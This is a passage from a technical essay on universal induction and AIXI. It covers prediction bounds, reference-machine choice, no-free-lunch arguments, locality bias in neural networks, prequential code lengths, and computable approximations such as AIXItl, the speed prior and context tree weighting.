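Here $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$, and the inner sum averages over all possible histories, weighted by their true probabilities. The plus sign means the inequality holds up to an additive constant. If $\mu$ has a 100-bit program, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 35, plus that constant. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,500, apart from the constant's contribution.

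The bound does not determine when the errors happen. In his list of open problems, Hutter notes that the probability $M$ assigns to a wrong bit at step $t$ is at least $2^{-K(t)}$. Forecasts can therefore be poor at steps that are easy to describe, such as the millionth. Rules like "the switch lights the lamp until next Tuesday" have short programs if the date of the change is easy to describe, and $M$ assigns them some weight until that date has passed.

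Another bound covers decisions. Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, and let $L_M$ and $L_\mu$ be the expected total costs of deciding with $M$ and with the true distribution. Then Hutter has

$$L_M-L_\mu\ \le\ 2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L_\mu\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}.$$

With the 90 per cent coin, someone who always guesses heads is wrong about 1,000 times in 10,000 tosses. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, $M$ makes at most 665 more mistakes than that. Over a million tosses, this limit rises to about 5,400 but falls from 6.7 to 0.5 per cent of all tosses. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution, "ignoring computational issues". That is a large exception, because no program can compute $M$.

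### Does the choice of machine matter?

Hutter calls a model unbiased if its definition does not depend on the true environment. $M$ is unbiased in this sense, but which explanations count as simple depends on the reference machine. Odds of 100,000 to one in favor of the wall switch over the distant door correspond to a difference of about 17 bits in program length. A reference machine with a very short instruction for "a week after the door closes" could reverse those odds.

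The *invariance theorem* limits the effect. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. Since $U$ is universal, it has a program that translates any program for $V$, known as a compiler. If the compiler is $c$ bits long, then putting it in front of a program for $V$ gives a program for $U$, so

$$K_U(x)\ \le\ K_V(x)+c.$$

A compiler in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, usually with a different constant. Neither constant depends on $x$. Leike and Hutter conclude that compression and prediction work with any universal machine, because switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence only by a constant.

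The constant can still be large compared with the data. A 10,000-bit compiler hardly matters for a gigabyte of text, which is eight billion bits. But if the data are one bit about a lamp from each of a thousand evenings, a difference of 10,000 bits could make the prior outweigh all the data. Leike and Hutter likewise note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, the theory does not guarantee fewer than $m$ errors in the first $m$ predictions.

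### Bad priors for agents

A bad reference machine can do far more harm to an agent than to a predictor. A predictor observes the next bit whatever it forecast, so the data eventually correct its prior, whereas an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct reference machines that make AIXI behave badly.

Their *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy they choose. Call the policy $\pi$, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter define one extra environment, $\nu$, which behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ stops giving rewards forever. The new prior is

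$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While AIXI follows $\pi$, it never gets evidence against $\nu$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations. Its belief in $\nu$ therefore stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 99 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible reward at every step, AIXI then expects at most 0.0099 from leaving $\pi$. It keeps to $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and if $\pi$ never touches the wall switch, AIXI never finds out what the switch does.

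This can happen even with a small constant. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, Leike and Hutter's formula gives a compiler of only about seven bits to run the good machine's programs on the bad one. Seven bits would hardly matter for pure prediction. But in a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could stay with a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right.

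In another construction, the *indifference prior*, the machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask, with one bit per step determining whether the environment receives the agent's action or its opposite. All masks are equally likely, so every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of observations and rewards. If AIXI's lifetime is $m$ steps, all policies are equally good, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

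These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it earns across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same machine. With a dogmatic prior, however, its score on a test that uses a different machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. On some machines, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this condition when the class includes all computable environments.

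The underlying problem is that Bayesian agents in general explore too little. Leike and Hutter mention BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration and, averaged over time, approaches the best achievable reward regardless of the reference machine. To do this, it has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

A natural reference machine would also help, but nobody can say which machines are natural. In 2009, Hutter called this the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. Markus Müller tried to solve it by letting machines simulate one another, with short compilers more probable than long ones. He looked for a stable distribution over machines to identify those easiest to simulate, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require short compilers to and from a reference machine, but Leike and Hutter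 object that someone must then choose that machine. In 2015, they saw no answer in sight.

### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general learner, whatever its reference machine. In David Wolpert's version for supervised learning, every learner correctly labels an average of 50 per cent of unseen examples across all problems with two possible labels.

A row of three cells shows why. Each cell is 0 or 1, so there are eight possible rows. A learner sees the first two cells and guesses the third. One learner always guesses that the third cell matches the second, and another always guesses that it differs.

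| Cells seen | Correct guess if the third is 0 | Correct guess if the third is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Same | Opposite |
| 0, 1 | Opposite | Same |
| 1, 0 | Same | Opposite |
| 1, 1 | Opposite | Same |

Each learner is right in four of the eight rows. So is any other method, including universal induction, because whatever it guesses after seeing two cells is right for exactly one of the two possible rows.

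The theorem depends on counting all eight rows equally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how strange this is with a sequence of one million ones. If all sequences are equally likely, the next bit is still as likely to be 0 as 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls the assumption "misguided" and says it "seems absurd" for real situations. The treatise argues that Solomonoff's method needs the environment to have some structure, but nobody has to specify in advance what kind. Goldblum and colleagues cite *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) for the similar reply that a preference for simple labelings is enough to learn from simple data.

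Under another version of the theorem, which does not average over problems, every learner has some task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly. Goldblum and colleagues reply that such failures matter only if the learner encounters these tasks.

### Are real data simple?

Almost all possible data are incompressible. At most one bit string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues, who first released their paper in 2023, use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If a data set has $n$ examples with random labels from $C$ classes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier $p$ has an average log loss, in natural units, of at least

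$$\ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\big(K(p)+2\log_2K(p)+\log_2(1/\delta)+c\big).$$

Suppose there are a million examples, two classes and a 10,000-bit classifier. Pure guessing takes one bit per label. With 99 per cent probability, the classifier can reduce this by only about 0.01 bits per label, ignoring the constant. A classifier long enough to store all the labels could do better on this data set, but it would not have learned anything about new examples.

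Goldblum and colleagues then checked whether real data look like this. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews with bzip2, a standard compression program. Including the decompression program, the result took up 393.2 megabytes, compared with 836.7 when they randomly shuffled the data first. A collection of recorded speech took up 8.36 gigabytes in order and 9.69 shuffled. If all data sets of the same size were equally likely, the chance of compressing the reviews this well would be below $10^{-1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$.

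This rules out the uniform distribution for these data, but it does not show whether a learner should favour simplicity or locality. Much of the structure bzip2 finds is local, because it groups characters by the text right next to them. A learner that expects neighbours to agree also beats 50 per cent if they agree in most of the rows it meets.

In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on data without meaningful neighbourhoods. They turned each record from tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one column's value in each pixel. The network still predicted the labels well, and they could explain most of its performance by how far they could compress the trained network. So a locality bias does not prevent learning when neighbourhoods are meaningless, at least in a network with nine layers. The experiment does not show how many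 extra examples the network needed because of the mismatch.

### Do neural networks prefer simple data?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks generalise because real data is simple and the networks are biased towards simplicity. They tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position $i$. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, much as the universal prior falls with program length. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller ones.

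They also generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits with GPT-2, an earlier model, before and after training on text. Here they measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36.

| GPT-2 version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
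| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that even the untrained networks prefer simple sequences. The difference is statistically clear but tiny, about 0.4 on a scale of 100. Nearly all of the preference in this test came from training. The measure also mixes simplicity with nearness in time. To predict the next bit of a sequence that repeats every two bits, one can look two steps back, but if the sequence repeats every fifty bits, one has to look fifty steps back. By this measure the second sequence is more complex, even if a short program generates its block of fifty.

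### Choosing a bias automatically

People often cite no-free-lunch theorems to argue that an expert has to choose a suitable learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the data can make this choice cheaply. Suppose one tests $N$ models on $n$ examples they were not trained on and keeps the best. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model's true error exceeds its measured error by at most

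$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 million models, 20,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the formula bounds the gap at 2.4 percentage points, so their claim of less than 3.4 holds. The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, and picking one out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. A universal prior likewise penalizes a hypothesis by the number of bits needed to specify it.

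They also combined two image classifiers, the convolutional network GoogLeNet and the transformer ViT-B/16, into one that prefers the simpler classifier unless the data favour the other. The transformer can relate any part of an image to any other from the first layer. The CIFAR collections have 50,000 training images each, and ImageNet has more than a million. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly.

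| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combination | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination was about as good as the better model on two of the collections and 3.2 points worse on CIFAR-100. This suggests that a soft preference for a convolutional network can keep most of the benefit on small data sets without hurting performance on large ones. But the two networks differ in size and in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of locality.

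Goldblum and colleagues call several of their experiments proofs of concept and acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real data sets are like. Their sample is also biased, because researchers tend to collect data they expect to be learnable. Even if all data so far have been compressible, concluding that future data will be too requires induction, so using this evidence to justify induction is circular, as Hume argued.

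## How does a built-in locality bias differ from universal induction?

A locality bias can rule out distant causes or treat them as less likely. A *hard bias* gives non-local hypotheses a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise, as in the example of the black ravens. A *soft bias* gives them a small weight. The universal prior is soft in this sense because it excludes only rules that no program can compute, which a network running on a computer can't represent exactly either.

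Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the convolutional network as his standard example of a hard bias. One could soften the bias by keeping all the connections of a fully connected network and adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty would grow with the size of any weight a convolutional network lacks, and with the differences between weights it would share.

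In a simpler running example, Wilson fits curves with polynomials and adds a penalty of $\gamma^j w_j^2$ for the coefficient $w_j$ of $x^j$, where $\gamma$ is greater than 1. High powers remain available, but the fit uses them only if they improve the match to the data enough to outweigh the penalty. In his tests on three curves, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as a 2nd-order polynomial on small data sets and an unpenalised 15th-order one on large data sets.

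If we replace the power $j$ with the distance between a unit and a pixel, the same formula gives a soft locality bias. How soft it is depends on $\gamma$. At a distance of 28 pixels, the width of a digit image, a weight of 1 has a penalty of about 14 if $\gamma$ is 1.1, but about 268 million if $\gamma$ is 2, which makes the bias hard in practice.

A bound that Wilson discusses shows what a low weight costs. Suppose a hypothesis $h$ has prior weight $P(h)$ and its errors lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true average error exceeds its average error on $n$ training examples by at most

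$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

With 60,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 1.2 percentage points for a weight of $2^{-20}$ and 7.6 points for a weight of $2^{-1000}$. More data reduces both figures, but for a weight of zero the bound is infinite however many examples there are.

Wilson considers hard biases unnecessary and arguably undesirable. His best evidence is work by Marc Finzi and colleagues on symmetries. Rotating a molecule does not change its properties. On molecules, a network with a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in. Where the symmetry was only approximate, or absent, the soft version did much better. These experiments tested symmetry, so they support his view of locality only by analogy. A soft locality bias also takes more computation than a hard one. In the example of the small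 digit image, the network would have to train 451,584 weights instead of 25.

### What does distance cost?

The universal prior contains no measure of distance, but it might favour nearness indirectly, because small numbers tend to have short descriptions. For example, a learner might see a very long row of cells, each 0 or 1 at random. A second later, every cell takes the value that the cell $r$ places to its left had before. The learner has to predict the new row one cell at a time, without knowing $r$. A wrong value of $r$ predicts about half the cells correctly.

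The comparison uses three learners. The first has a hard bias and considers only distances from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The second has a soft bias and gives distance $r$ weight $2^{-r}$. The third imitates the universal prior by weighting each distance according to the length of its description in a small code.

In this code, a description of $r$ starts with a 0 or a 1. If it starts with a 0, the next five bits give the number of binary digits in $r$, and the digits themselves follow. If it starts with a 1, the next five bits give an exponent, and $r$ is 2 to that power. The number 337 has nine binary digits, 101010001, so its description takes 15 bits. The number 1,024 has eleven binary digits, but it is 2 to the power of 10, so its description takes only 6 bits.

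The table gives an upper limit on each learner's total log loss over a million cells. By dominance, this limit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the weight the learner gives to the true distance. If no distance from 1 to 5 fits, the learner with the hard bias can only guess, so its log loss is 1 bit per cell. The figures are illustrative arithmetic, not experimental results.

| True distance | Only 1 to 5 allowed | Weight halves at every step | Weight depends on description |
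|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 337 | 1,000,000 | 337 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 26 |

Writing out a distance $r$ takes about $\log_2 r$ bits, so making the distance a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits. Each cell supplies up to one bit of evidence, so ten more cells are roughly enough to make up for it. The universal prior therefore favours nearness, but too mildly to have much effect on learning. With a prior weight that halves at every step, the number of bits grows in proportion to the distance. At a distance of a million places, a learner with this prior may do no better over a million cells than one with a hard locality bias.

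When the hard locality bias is right, it saves less than 7 bits compared with the description code, however long the row, but when it is wrong, it loses one bit on every cell.

In this code, a distance of 1,024 takes nine fewer bits to describe than a distance of 337, although it is about three times as far. That gives 1,024 odds of 512 to one over 337. Another reference machine could easily reverse a difference of nine bits, but on any machine, some very large numbers have much shorter descriptions than most smaller numbers of similar length. Two to the power of a million takes about 20 bits to describe, plus a constant, while most numbers with a million binary digits have no description much shorter than a million bits.

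The universal prior favours wiring that has a short overall description, even if the connections themselves are long. Suppose that each of 1,000 cells reads either its left or its right neighbour, chosen by a separate coin toss. Each connection spans only one place, but describing the wiring takes 1,000 bits. If every cell instead reads the cell 1,024 places to its left, one short rule describes all the connections.

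This also helps with images. A computer stores a digit image as a string of 784 numbers, row after row, so the pixel below any given pixel is 28 places later in the string. In the small code, a distance of 28 takes 11 bits and a distance of 1 takes 6. A universal learner therefore needs about five extra bits, only once, to treat the pixel below as it treats the pixel beside it.

A learner that expects neighbours to agree can still have an advantage over universal induction when the rest of the data has no pattern. Hutter describes a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. He writes that any child would soon predict the repeated bits, but in 2009 it was unknown whether universal induction would. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not apply, because no computable distribution generated the sequence. Dominance does apply,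 but it limits only the total loss, so the universal prior $M$ could in principle gain on the irregular bits and lose on the repeated ones. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that $M$ learns such patterns if its forecasts are rescaled to add up to one, but can fail without the rescaling.

### Scrambling the pixels

Suppose somebody moves the pixels of every digit image around at random, using the same rearrangement for all images. The first pixel can go to any of 784 positions, the second to any of the remaining 783, and so on. That makes 784! possible orders, and naming one of them takes

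$$\log_2(784!)\approx 6{,}413\ \text{bits}.$$

A label with ten equally likely values carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, bits of information, so specifying one order takes as many bits as about 1,930 such labels.

If a program predicts labels well from ordinary images, a longer program can predict them equally well from shuffled images by storing the order, putting the pixels back and running the first program. For universal induction, shuffling therefore raises the limit on $M$'s total loss by about 6,413 bits, plus a constant for the instructions that put the pixels back. The increase is the same for sixty thousand images as for sixty million.

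When the data lack local structure, a convolutional network cannot recover after a one-time penalty, because more examples will not change which pixels its windows contain. The network can still learn something, as it did when Goldblum and colleagues turned tables into images, but it permanently loses the advantage that locality gave it.

A fully connected network is not a good substitute for universal induction, even though scrambling the pixels does not affect it. The network starts out treating all pixel orders alike, whereas the universal prior gives more weight to orders that are easy to describe. If the scrambling only turned each image upside down, universal induction would need just a few extra bits of program.

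Even for an order without any pattern, 6,413 bits is probably too high. The corners of digit images are almost always blank, so it hardly matters where those pixels go. Researchers who scramble images also usually have a computer generate the order from a short starting number called a seed. A program could then reproduce the order from the seed and the generator, which together might take a few thousand bits or less.

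The learner also sees the images, not only the labels. Nearby pixels in the original images tend to have similar values, so a short program could look for an arrangement that puts similar pixels side by side instead of storing the order. Universal induction counts these savings but ignores how long it would take to find such programs.

### How much can a built-in bias gain?

Dominance also limits how much better than universal induction any learner can do, whatever its bias. Suppose a complete image classifier, including its wiring and training procedure, fits into a file of 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. Its total log loss can then be at most about 80,000 bits lower than $M$'s, on any data. (Here $M$ takes the images as given and predicts only the labels.)

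The estimate is approximate because it leaves out several small or unknown amounts. The program also has to mark where the file ends, for which Goldblum and colleagues allow twice the base-2 logarithm of the file's length, or 33 bits here. Dominance adds a constant, and the reference machine needs an interpreter for the programming language the file is written in. Nobody can calculate these constants without choosing a reference machine.

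The file must contain all the code needed to run the learner. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the learner's source code, its software libraries and any supporting code that a general computer needs toward program length. Ten kilobytes is plausible for a small convolutional network written from scratch, but standard machine learning libraries are far larger. The same paper leaves out program length when it compares methods that differ by only a few lines of code.

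Locality takes a few lines of code to specify. A programmer can turn a fully connected layer into a locally connected one by adding a condition that keeps a connection only if the pixel is within two rows and two columns of the unit's position. If the condition takes 60 characters at 8 bits each, it adds 480 bits to the program. So building in locality saves at most about 480 bits of description, apart from constants, compared with a universal learner that has already found a good fully connected classifier.

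The 80,000-bit limit is a very weak guarantee for small data sets. Encoding the labels of the 60,000 training images in MNIST takes 199,000 bits without any learning, and good networks reduce this to a few thousand. The 80,000 extra bits that $M$ may need are therefore many times such a network's total. Over a billion labels, however, 80,000 bits amount to 0.00008 bits per label.

### Measuring code lengths

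We have to measure the log loss of real networks while they learn to see whether locality gains hundreds of bits or hundreds of thousands. In *prequential coding*, a network predicts the next label, incurs a log loss, and then trains on that label before predicting another. The total loss is a code length for all the labels. The same total appears in the dominance bound as the computable predictor's loss.

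Blier and Ollivier (2018) explain the method in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* using two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Bob can train the same network in the same way on the labels he has already received, so Alice never has to send its weights. Sending a million weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending the CIFAR-10 labels without a network.

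The weights still affect the total, because a network that needs many examples to find good weights makes poor forecasts until it finds them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the prequential code depends on the learning algorithm but has no separate penalty for the model's complexity. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the total already contains the information in the trained weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim, showing that the extra loss from having to learn is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the weights the algorithm tends to produce.

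In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) compared several learners on the same MNIST images. Their convolutional network had four layers with windows of 5 by 5 pixels, and their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units. One of the fully connected networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also tested logistic regression, which only adds up weighted pixels. They reported results in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

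| Learner | Nats more than the convolutional network | Converted to bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with dropout | 3,057 | 4,410 |
| Fully connected | 3,310 | 4,775 |
| Logistic regression | 15,293 | 22,063 |

The convolutional network's advantage over the plain fully connected one averages about 0.08 bits per label, or about 4,800 bits over 60,000 labels. That total is about ten times the 480 bits that a line of code for locality might take. Even if a universal learner initially preferred the shorter fully connected program, these data would more than outweigh that preference.

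The convolutional network's 4,775-bit advantage is smaller than the 6,413 bits needed to specify a random order of the pixels. On scrambled MNIST images, universal induction would therefore have a better guarantee from a fully connected network than from a program that stores the order and then uses a convolutional network. The difference is about 1,600 bits, ignoring the lengths of the networks' own programs. With more images, the convolutional network's advantage could grow to exceed the bits needed to store the order.

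Locality doesn't account for all of the 4,775-bit gap between the convolutional and fully connected networks in the 2020 comparison. Convolutional networks also share weights, and their code lengths can differ greatly from each other. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) reports code lengths of 4,400 and 2,100 nats on MNIST for two convolutional networks. The difference is about 3,300 bits, more than two thirds of the 2020 gap.

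On ImageNet, a convolutional network called ResNet-50 needed 2.21 million nats to encode the labels, and a transformer called DeiT-S needed 2.73 million. The gap is about 520,000 nats, or 750,000 bits. If the program for training ResNet-50 fitted into 80,000 bits, universal induction would need at least 670,000 fewer bits than DeiT-S, ignoring the constants.

This comparison doesn't isolate locality either. Hand-tuning ResNet-50 reduced its code length by a further 280,000 nats, more than half of its lead over the transformer. Image transformers also usually cut a picture into square patches, which preserves some locality. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes a version that removes it by treating each pixel as a separate input and giving the network no advance information about which pixels are neighbours.

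### When do learners pay for flexibility?

A learner that considers more possibilities usually incurs most of its extra loss at the beginning. On ImageNet, the transformer's loss averaged about 0.4 nats per image more than ResNet-50's over the whole run, but by the end the gap was only 0.11 nats on separate test images. Most of the transformer's extra loss therefore came from earlier predictions.

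Bornschein, Li and Hutter showed the same effect in a cleaner experiment. They laid three random MNIST digits on top of one another, one in red, one in green and one in blue. The label always gave the red digit, so the other two were irrelevant. A convolutional network that received only the red digit had a code length about 300 nats, or 430 bits, shorter than networks that also received green or blue. Most of this difference arose in the first 2,000 or so of 100,000 examples, after which the networks predicted almost equally well. The irrelevant inputs here were colours rather than distant pixels, but the experiment shows how inputs that a learner could have excluded from the start can add a limited amount to its code length.

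A learner can need many more examples if it has to find out which of many inputs matter. Wang and Wu study a function of $d$ inputs that depends on local structure. A locally connected network can learn it from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. They prove that locality alone reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about $d$ compared with a fully connected network, ignoring logarithmic terms. Universal induction avoids this factor because a program can encode a local rule for all $d$ inputs at once. Its extra loss depends on the length of the rule's description, not on the number of connections the rule excludes.

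Flexible learners can also reduce their early losses by starting with a simpler method. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network at first predicted worse than uniform guessing. Its individual forecasts became better than guessing after about 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 images to make up for its early losses. When they switched to whichever of several predictors worked best at each stage, the total loss fell from 45,300 to 34,600 bits, and recording the switches added a negligible number of bits. Universal induction includes such combinations automatically, since a program that starts with one predictor and later switches to another is itself a computable predictor.

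## What happens when a universal learner must run on a real computer?

The guarantees of universal induction limit how much data a learner needs, but not how much computing time. Hutter uses RSA, a standard method of encryption, to show how much this leaves out. The receiver publishes a number $n$, the product of two large primes. Anyone can use $n$ to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it quickly. The rule "find the prime factors of $n$, then decrypt" is enough to read the messages, and its program is short for any $n$, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. But if $n$ has 2,048 binary digits, nobody knows how to factor it on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

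Hutter calls this separation of data efficiency from computing time one of the key insights behind his theory. The separation also matters for locality, because a learner that ignores distant causes has fewer explanations to search through, whether or not it also needs fewer examples.

### Trying every program

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called *AIXItl*, considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program is a complete agent, which proposes an action and claims a certain amount of future reward. In brief, AIXItl works like this:

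1. Go through all possible proofs up to a fixed length, and keep the programs that some proof shows never claim more reward than they can expect.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run each remaining program for up to $t$ steps. A program that runs out of time claims zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

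The proofs prevent a useless program from being selected every time by outputting an enormous reward estimate. AIXItl's provable estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within its limits. A good program is still excluded if no short proof about it exists.

Each cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. Suppose $l$ is 100 bits, which is about twelve characters of ordinary code, and $t$ is a billion steps. There are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ programs of that length, so a supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. The condition that makes a network locally connected takes 60 characters, so it would not fit within this limit. Checking the proofs at the start takes even longer, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

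Hutter also considers keeping AIXI's mixture but restricting it to environments that a short program can compute quickly. The resulting agent takes about $2^l$ times as long as brute-force planning in a single known environment. In chess, it would match any player that searches all continuations by brute force in a reasonable time, but Hutter notes that such a player is very poor. He expects it to be very difficult to remove the factor of $2^l$ without giving up universality. To reduce the computation, he recommends supplying special-purpose methods from the start, many of them probably for simplifying the agent's inputs and outputs. A convolutional layer is one such method.

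### Does charging for time favour local rules?

A learner can penalize each program for its running time instead of setting a fixed time limit. *Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, does this for problems whose answers are easy to check. In phase $i$, it runs every program of length $\ell$ up to $i$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A program of length $\ell$ that solves the problem in $t$ steps succeeds in about phase $\ell+\log_2 t$. The search up to that point takes on the order of $2^\ell t$ steps, so adding one bit to the program's length increases the search time about as much as doubling its running time.

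Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, from 2002, applies the same idea to prediction. A simple version divides each program's weight by its running time:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps program $p$ needs to print $x$. Schmidhuber's original version penalises length more heavily, but treats time in the same way. Under this formula, a 100-bit program that takes a billion steps has about the same weight as a 120-bit program that takes a thousand. A common estimate for breaking 2,048-bit RSA is about $2^{112}$ steps, so the decryption rule that AIXI learns almost for free would cost about 112 bits more.

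Neither method is defined in terms of distance, so whether they favour local rules depends on the machine. Suppose each bit in a sequence matches the bit $r$ places earlier 90 per cent of the time. On a machine with a single tape and a head that moves one cell per step, each look-up takes about $r$ steps. The speed prior's penalty for this rule is therefore about $\log_2 r$ bits larger than it would be for $r=1$, which is 10 bits for a distance of 1,024 and 20 bits for a distance of a million. If the machine has a second head that follows $r$ places behind the first, each look-up takes one step at any distance, and the extra penalty almost disappears.

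Penalizing computation time favours rules with few inputs. For the small digit image, computing 451,584 connections takes about 31 times as long as computing 14,400, which adds about 5 bits to the penalty. But if the machine can reach every memory cell equally fast, 14,400 connections scattered across the image take no longer than 14,400 short ones.

These calculations follow from the definitions and do not settle how a learner with a speed prior would treat real images. They suggest that any preference for nearness would be mild and would depend on the machine. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Hutter proved loss bounds for speed priors in 2016. Suwandi (2026) notes in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that these bounds hold under assumptions about how the data arise.

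### Context tree weighting

The best-known working approximation of AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, gives up universality and considers a much smaller class of explanations. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) described it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. The agent plans by simulating a sample of possible futures instead of working through all of them. For prediction, it replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with *context tree weighting*, a method from the 1990s for predicting bits.

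Context tree weighting averages the forecasts of many small decision trees. Each tree starts from the most recent bit and may then branch on the bit before that, and so on, up to a fixed depth $D$. The end of each path, called a leaf, holds a probability that the next bit is 1. In one of Veness and colleagues' examples, the tree stops after the most recent bit if that bit is 1, but looks one bit further back if it is 0. The string 1110 ends in 10, so the tree uses the leaf for that ending, which gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

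The prior gives more weight to small trees. Each tree has a binary code, with a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf shallower than depth $D$. A tree whose code has length $\ell$ gets weight $2^{-\ell}$. There are five possible trees when $D=2$.

| What the tree looks at | Code | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| The last bit | 100 | 1/8 |
| The last bit, and the one before if the last is 1 | 110 | 1/8 |
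| The last bit, and the one before if the last is 0 | 101 | 1/8 |
| Always the last two bits | 111 | 1/8 |

Each leaf learns its probability by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it predicts a 1 with probability $(b+\frac12)/(a+b+1)$.

Suppose the sequence starts with 10, which serves only as context, and continues with 101010. The first tree counts three ones and three zeros and gives these six bits a probability of 5/1,024. The other four trees separate the bits that follow a 0, which are always 1, from those that follow a 1, which are always 0. A leaf that contains the same bit three times gives those bits a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac56=\frac5{16}$. Two such leaves give $\frac{25}{256}$, which is 20 times the first tree's probability. The four trees together started with the same weight as the first one, so the odds are now 20 to 1 that the next bit depends on the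 last one. The mixture predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 6/7.

The number of trees grows extremely fast, from 5 at depth 2 to 458,330 at depth 5. Context tree weighting averages them all exactly without listing them. For each possible context $n$ shorter than $D$ bits, it computes

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

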